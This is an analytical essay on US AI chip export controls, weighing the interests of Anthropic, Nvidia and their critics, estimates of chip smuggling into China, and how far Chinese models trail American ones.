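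On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, a problem it considered minor. The models were offline for nearly three weeks.

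The order's direct cost is uncertain. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* points out that the models were expensive to run and that Anthropic was giving subscribers two weeks' access before charging extra, so the order also cut short a subsidy. The damage to customers' confidence may last longer. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Axios that buyers could no longer be sure of access to future American models, which he called "a big advantage to open models".

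When officials applied export controls to Anthropic's own models, some critics thought the company had brought this on itself. Jon Decker, who runs the advocacy group American Commitment, made that argument in the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026), noting that Anthropic had already lobbied for months for export controls on Nvidia's chips. But the administration official he quotes blamed Anthropic's warnings that AI might destroy the world, not its position on chips.

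Still, the order somewhat resembled what Anthropic had asked for. Six months earlier, Chhabra had urged restrictions on Chinese companies' access to frontier models, but the order covered every foreigner. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected to the thin evidence and the lack of a transparent legal process.

### What the critics stand to gain

Nvidia has far more money at stake in this dispute than Anthropic gave up in its cut-off. In autumn 2025, Nvidia stood to make as much as $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year. That is a hundred times Anthropic's lost revenue, even if the loss was as high as $500 million. If a financial interest discredits an argument, Nvidia's warning that Huawei will gain markets because of the controls deserves more suspicion than Amodei's essay. Either argument could still be right.

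Hugging Face's interest is less direct. It benefits when developers release good open models for it to host, and many of the best are Chinese. Wolf therefore had a business reason to praise DeepSeek's openness and to dislike an essay that played down DeepSeek's achievement. It is harder to say how much chip controls would hurt Hugging Face, because they might weaken future Chinese models, but developers elsewhere could release others.

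Sacks is also a venture capitalist. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest. She said he had followed the ethics rules and that the government job had cost him money.

Sacks's investments don't clearly favour or oppose chip export controls. A start-up that builds on Chinese open-weight models gains if Chinese developers have plenty of compute, but a start-up that rents GPUs may pay less if China can't buy them. His conflict of interest is clearer when he opposes state AI laws, which could impose costs directly on companies he has invested in.

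### Whose lobbying prevailed?

For most of the two years after January 2025, chip export rules moved against Anthropic's position, which suggests that the company had not captured chip policy.

| Date | Decision | Whom it suited |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Government stops sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Anthropic |
| May 2025 | Government rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule | Nvidia |
| July and August 2025 | Government lets H20 sales resume, for a 15% share of the proceeds | Nvidia |
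| December 2025 | Congress drops the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill | Nvidia |
| December 2025 | Government allows sales of the more powerful H200 | Nvidia |
| November 2026 | Government tightens the restrictions again | Anthropic |

The H20 decision is the most plausible example of Anthropic influencing policy, since Amodei had called for it in his essay less than three months earlier. But members of Congress had called for it too, and the government reversed it in July, within days of a meeting between Trump and Huang.

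The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Its sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, called it an "America First amendment". Stigler asked whether the form of oil quotas suited their public purpose or the industry's profits. By the same test, a rule that gives American buyers priority looks designed for companies that need chips. The act would have kept chips from the Chinese military only while American demand exceeded supply. It was therefore closer to Anthropic's commercial interest than an outright ban, which blocks sales whether or not chips are scarce.

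Nvidia fought the proposal by portraying it as the work of AI "doomers", people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. This surprised the proposal's Republican supporters. The industry's lobbying got the clause removed, according to *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House*, an opinion column in BusinessWorld. The columnist thought the removal had cleared the way for the government to lift restrictions on Nvidia's higher-end chips the same week, though it was unclear whether Beijing would let Chinese companies buy them. About a week earlier, Chhabra had asked senators to resist sales of H200-class chips.

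These defeats also weaken the claim in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) that Amodei's call for tighter chip controls was partly an attempt to win over the Trump administration. The White House had spent much of the previous year loosening those controls, so calling for tighter ones was an unlikely way to please it. The paper's account of Anthropic's motives is more convincing on safety testing. It argues that mandatory tests would cost Anthropic little, since it already runs expensive tests, and would burden start-ups and universities much more.

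The tightening of chip controls in November 2026 suited Anthropic, but that is not evidence that Anthropic caused it. The company had spent the year in disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. Commerce, which administers the controls, forced Anthropic's best models offline in June, and it is unlikely to have done that if it were under Anthropic's influence.

Nvidia has a better record of getting what it wanted, which raises the possibility of what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, where an industry weakens the rules that bind it. Its victories don't prove capture either, because the administration was also negotiating with China over trade and had secured a share of the H20 proceeds. Some officials may also have believed that selling American technology everywhere is the best way to stay ahead. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, describes that view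 in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He thinks its supporters ignore how much of the technology will end up in China, while supporters of strict controls ignore the revenue that American companies lose and the foreign competitors that a ban encourages.

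## Does the security case hold, whoever makes it?

Amodei was right that China can't make enough advanced chips of its own. He badly underestimated smuggling, and Chinese models have stayed closer to American ones than his essay suggested. Evidence from outside Anthropic supports all three judgements, so a reader can reach them without trusting the company.

### What an interest can show

When someone selling a house says the roof is sound, the buyer learns very little, because the seller would probably say so even if it leaked. But the seller's interest in the sale isn't evidence of a leak, and it no longer matters if a surveyor inspects the roof and finds it sound.

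An interested speaker can also mislead without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to mention. For example, Amodei left out DeepSeek's prices, so readers of his essay have to look for omissions as well as errors. But a statement that hurts the speaker's own case deserves more trust.

The essay relies largely on Anthropic's word for three of its premises: what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost to train, how it did on internal tests, and how far DeepSeek's V3 fell short of it. Outsiders can sometimes inspect such things, but only on the company's terms. In October 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It is an improvement that readers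 can now trust METR instead of Anthropic, but they still can't check the evidence themselves.

The case for chip controls depends little on these three premises. Amodei used them to show that DeepSeek's low costs were normal, but if DeepSeek was far more efficient than anyone else, he would have seen even more reason to withhold chips. His argument depends much more on China's chip production, the limits of smuggling, and the claim that the country with the most chips will have the best models. Outsiders can investigate all of these.

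### How many chips China has

Amodei's forecast that Chinese chips wouldn't compete with American ones "any time soon" has held up well. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and thinks the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip is still weaker than Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, expects US production in 2026 to equal about 6.9 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, and Huawei's to equal between 62,000 and 160,000, or 1% to 2% as much.

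Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that even this wouldn't be enough for training at the largest scale, because many developers share the supply and many of the chips are defective.

His forecast about smuggling was much less accurate. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved about 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In the largest known case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about 80,000 chips worth $2.5 billion, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, the 466,000 chips would be worth more than $14 billion. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 211,000 chips, would be worth $6.6 billion.

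Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first took the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, which have the computing power of almost 300,000 H100s, and scaled up that figure on the guess that investigators had found about a quarter of the trade. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each was likely to sell. Together they gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

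Other estimates are of similar size, but they aren't independent. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. An analyst at ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025, and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method for its count of dealers. Trade statistics are a separate check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

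Juniewicz's analysis also comes from Epoch AI, which has taken grants from Open Philanthropy. That foundation's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. The tie is relevant, but Epoch AI lists its smuggling cases individually, so sceptics can check them. It also published numbers that contradict Amodei's essay, which a group trying to support the essay would be unlikely to do.

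Nvidia's claims have held up less well than Amodei's. Jensen Huang insisted for years that there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). At the Senate hearing in December 2026, he said he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025. Senators also asked him how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia servers to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes his answers as evasive.

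Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 of them in a late 2025 audit. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. But much of what Megaspeed did was probably legal. Until the government changed the rules in November 2026, Chinese companies could generally go to other countries to rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. Grunewald, who also co-wrote the CNAS estimate, thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identifies purchases by Chinese universities as another route.

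Epoch AI's figures make it possible to estimate how much compute was physically in China at the end of 2025. The 300,000 H100-equivalents in known cases were about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million. Adding the smuggled chips gives:

1.2 million + 0.66 million = 1.86 million H100-equivalents

Amodei had wanted to keep "millions of chips" out of China, so by this count the controls came close to failing within a year of his essay. But the rest of the world was buying chips much faster, so the gap in chips grew, as Amodei had expected. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share was falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Including smuggled chips would raise it to about 8%. One American company, xAI, had about as much compute as all the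 smugglers had delivered.

The controls aren't the only cause, since Chinese companies also have less money to spend. But Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI compute before the controls, and China would probably have passed 8% if its companies could have kept buying freely.

### What the controls cost

Critics say the controls have taught Chinese developers to be more efficient and have cost American companies sales. The first point is plausible, since a company short of chips has good reason to use them efficiently. But Anthropic has had far more chips than DeepSeek, and it believes it trains more efficiently than most of its competitors, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Scarcity may have sped up DeepSeek's work, but developers with plenty of chips also look for ways to train more efficiently.

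Nvidia did lose sales because of the controls, but it still earned a lot in China. Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s, which together had the computing power of only 220,000 H100s. That works out to about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $18,000 for the chips in the Supermicro case before any dealer's markup. The comparison understates the H20's value, because the chip is better at running models than its raw speed suggests, but the price gap helps explain why smuggling is profitable.

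It's also unclear that Nvidia would recover its Chinese market if the controls went away, because China's own restrictions account for some of the lost revenue. The US allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, and China then restricted imports. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US approved that chip in December 2025. At $31,000 each, they would be worth about $1.2 billion, a small fraction of the $50 billion a year Nvidia had hoped for.

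### How far Chinese models trail

China has 8% of the world's compute, but Kimi K3, the open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026, was not as far behind as it would have been if chips decided everything. It came within three points of Claude Fable 5 on an index of general ability, at about a fifth of the cost (Cross, 2026, *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*). Analysts thought it could narrow the gap to weeks (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*).

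The gap looks much larger in tests of cyberattack ability, which matter more to the security case. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined K3 that month, in part by testing whether it could build working attacks on known software flaws (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Even this lead may not last, given how soon Zhipu's model caught up with Mythos Preview.

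Amodei expected the period in which several companies could make good reasoning models to end quickly. That forecast has mostly failed, since Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba all had competitive models almost two years later.

He could reply that they needed American chips. Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes them. Researchers also found signs of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). The head of a leading Chinese AI firm had called the chip embargo his main obstacle, in the remark Amodei and Pottinger quoted. If K3 needed American chips, it shows that the controls leak and is weak evidence of what China could do without foreign chips.

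This reply is hard to test because it can explain any result. Supporters can say the controls are working if Chinese models fall behind, and that they need better enforcement if the models keep up. The rules of November 2026 offer a fairer test. They require licences for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and stop Chinese companies from renting large quantities of banned chips. If officials enforce these rules and Chinese models are still only a few months behind in 2028, chips matter less than Amodei thinks.

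### Distillation and better algorithms

Amodei's other explanation for the narrow gap is distillation. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic was using it as an argument for tighter export controls. This explanation also relies on testimony from an interested party, since an American AI company would rather believe that its competitors had copied it than that they had caught up. Only the company that runs a model can see who queries it and how heavily, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of K3's ability came from Claude and how much from Moonshot's own work.

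But if Amodei is right that distillation can bring China within a few months of the frontier, his 2025 claim is much weaker, because his unipolar world would last only a few months. That would be too short for the six months of safety work he had described to ChinaTalk.

He now makes a narrower claim. In his July post on Anthropic's website, he wrote that China cannot build more powerful models than the US without American chips, and cannot draw level through distillation. This is easier to defend, because distillation requires an existing model to learn from. On this view, chip controls keep the US from losing its lead, but the size of that lead depends on how well companies can protect their models from distillation.

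Anthropic itself has published the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with Amodei's original argument. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who worked on scaling laws with Amodei, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

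That is a surprisingly small number. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Over 90 days, the training would need:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 32,000 chips

DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips of that generation in January 2025, though many were weaker versions. The chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had delivered by the end of that year could do about 20 such runs at once. Renting 32,000 H100s for three months would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Amodei had expected developers to move to multi-billion-dollar models. Training costs did rise from the few tens of millions of dollars that Sonnet had cost, but for most Claude models they seem to have stayed far below a billion.

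The largest models may be an exception. Replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), forum commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" does not rule out Fable and Mythos having used more than 10²⁶ operations.

Kaplan's examples suggest how a model can improve without a larger first stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after that stage, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. A Chinese developer that learns the same techniques can make similar gains with a modest number of chips.

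Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements fit together because researchers need chips to find better algorithms. Most ideas fail, and the only way to learn which ones work is to try them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

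By this formula, a country with as much research talent as the US but a tenth of the research compute would make progress at about 35% of the American speed. The exponents are rough guesses, and the result covers only what researchers discover for themselves. They can also copy a method that has been published, or that an employee brings from a former employer, without repeating the failed experiments behind it.

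Chips also limit how many copies of a model a country can run. Amodei imagined "countries of geniuses in a datacenter", and the number of geniuses depends on hardware. A Chinese model as good as Claude would be much less useful to the Chinese army if it could run only a tenth as many copies.

So Kaplan's figures weaken the claim that China needs millions of chips to train a model near the frontier. They do much less to weaken the claim that chips determine who reaches new capabilities first and who can use them at scale. Anthropic also deserves some credit for publishing numbers that make its case for chip controls harder to argue, though publishing them also advertised the company's efficiency shortly before a planned share sale.

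### From better models to military power

Even if chip controls succeeded completely, that would show only that the US will have better AI, while Amodei's warning is about military dominance. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, objects that Amodei asserts the step from better AI to military dominance more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in models would outweigh manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances, and how China would react if the US were about to gain an overwhelming lead.

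A short lead can matter in some fields, such as codebreaking. The day before Huang testified, the National Security Agency and large technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. A country that can break another's codes has a serious advantage, even if the other can replace them within a few months.

Most military power takes longer to build. Amodei argued that China would benefit especially from having AI as good as America's because its large industrial base can turn designs into weapons. By the same reasoning, a lead in AI would give the US less military power than it would give China, because the US has fewer factories to build the weapons.
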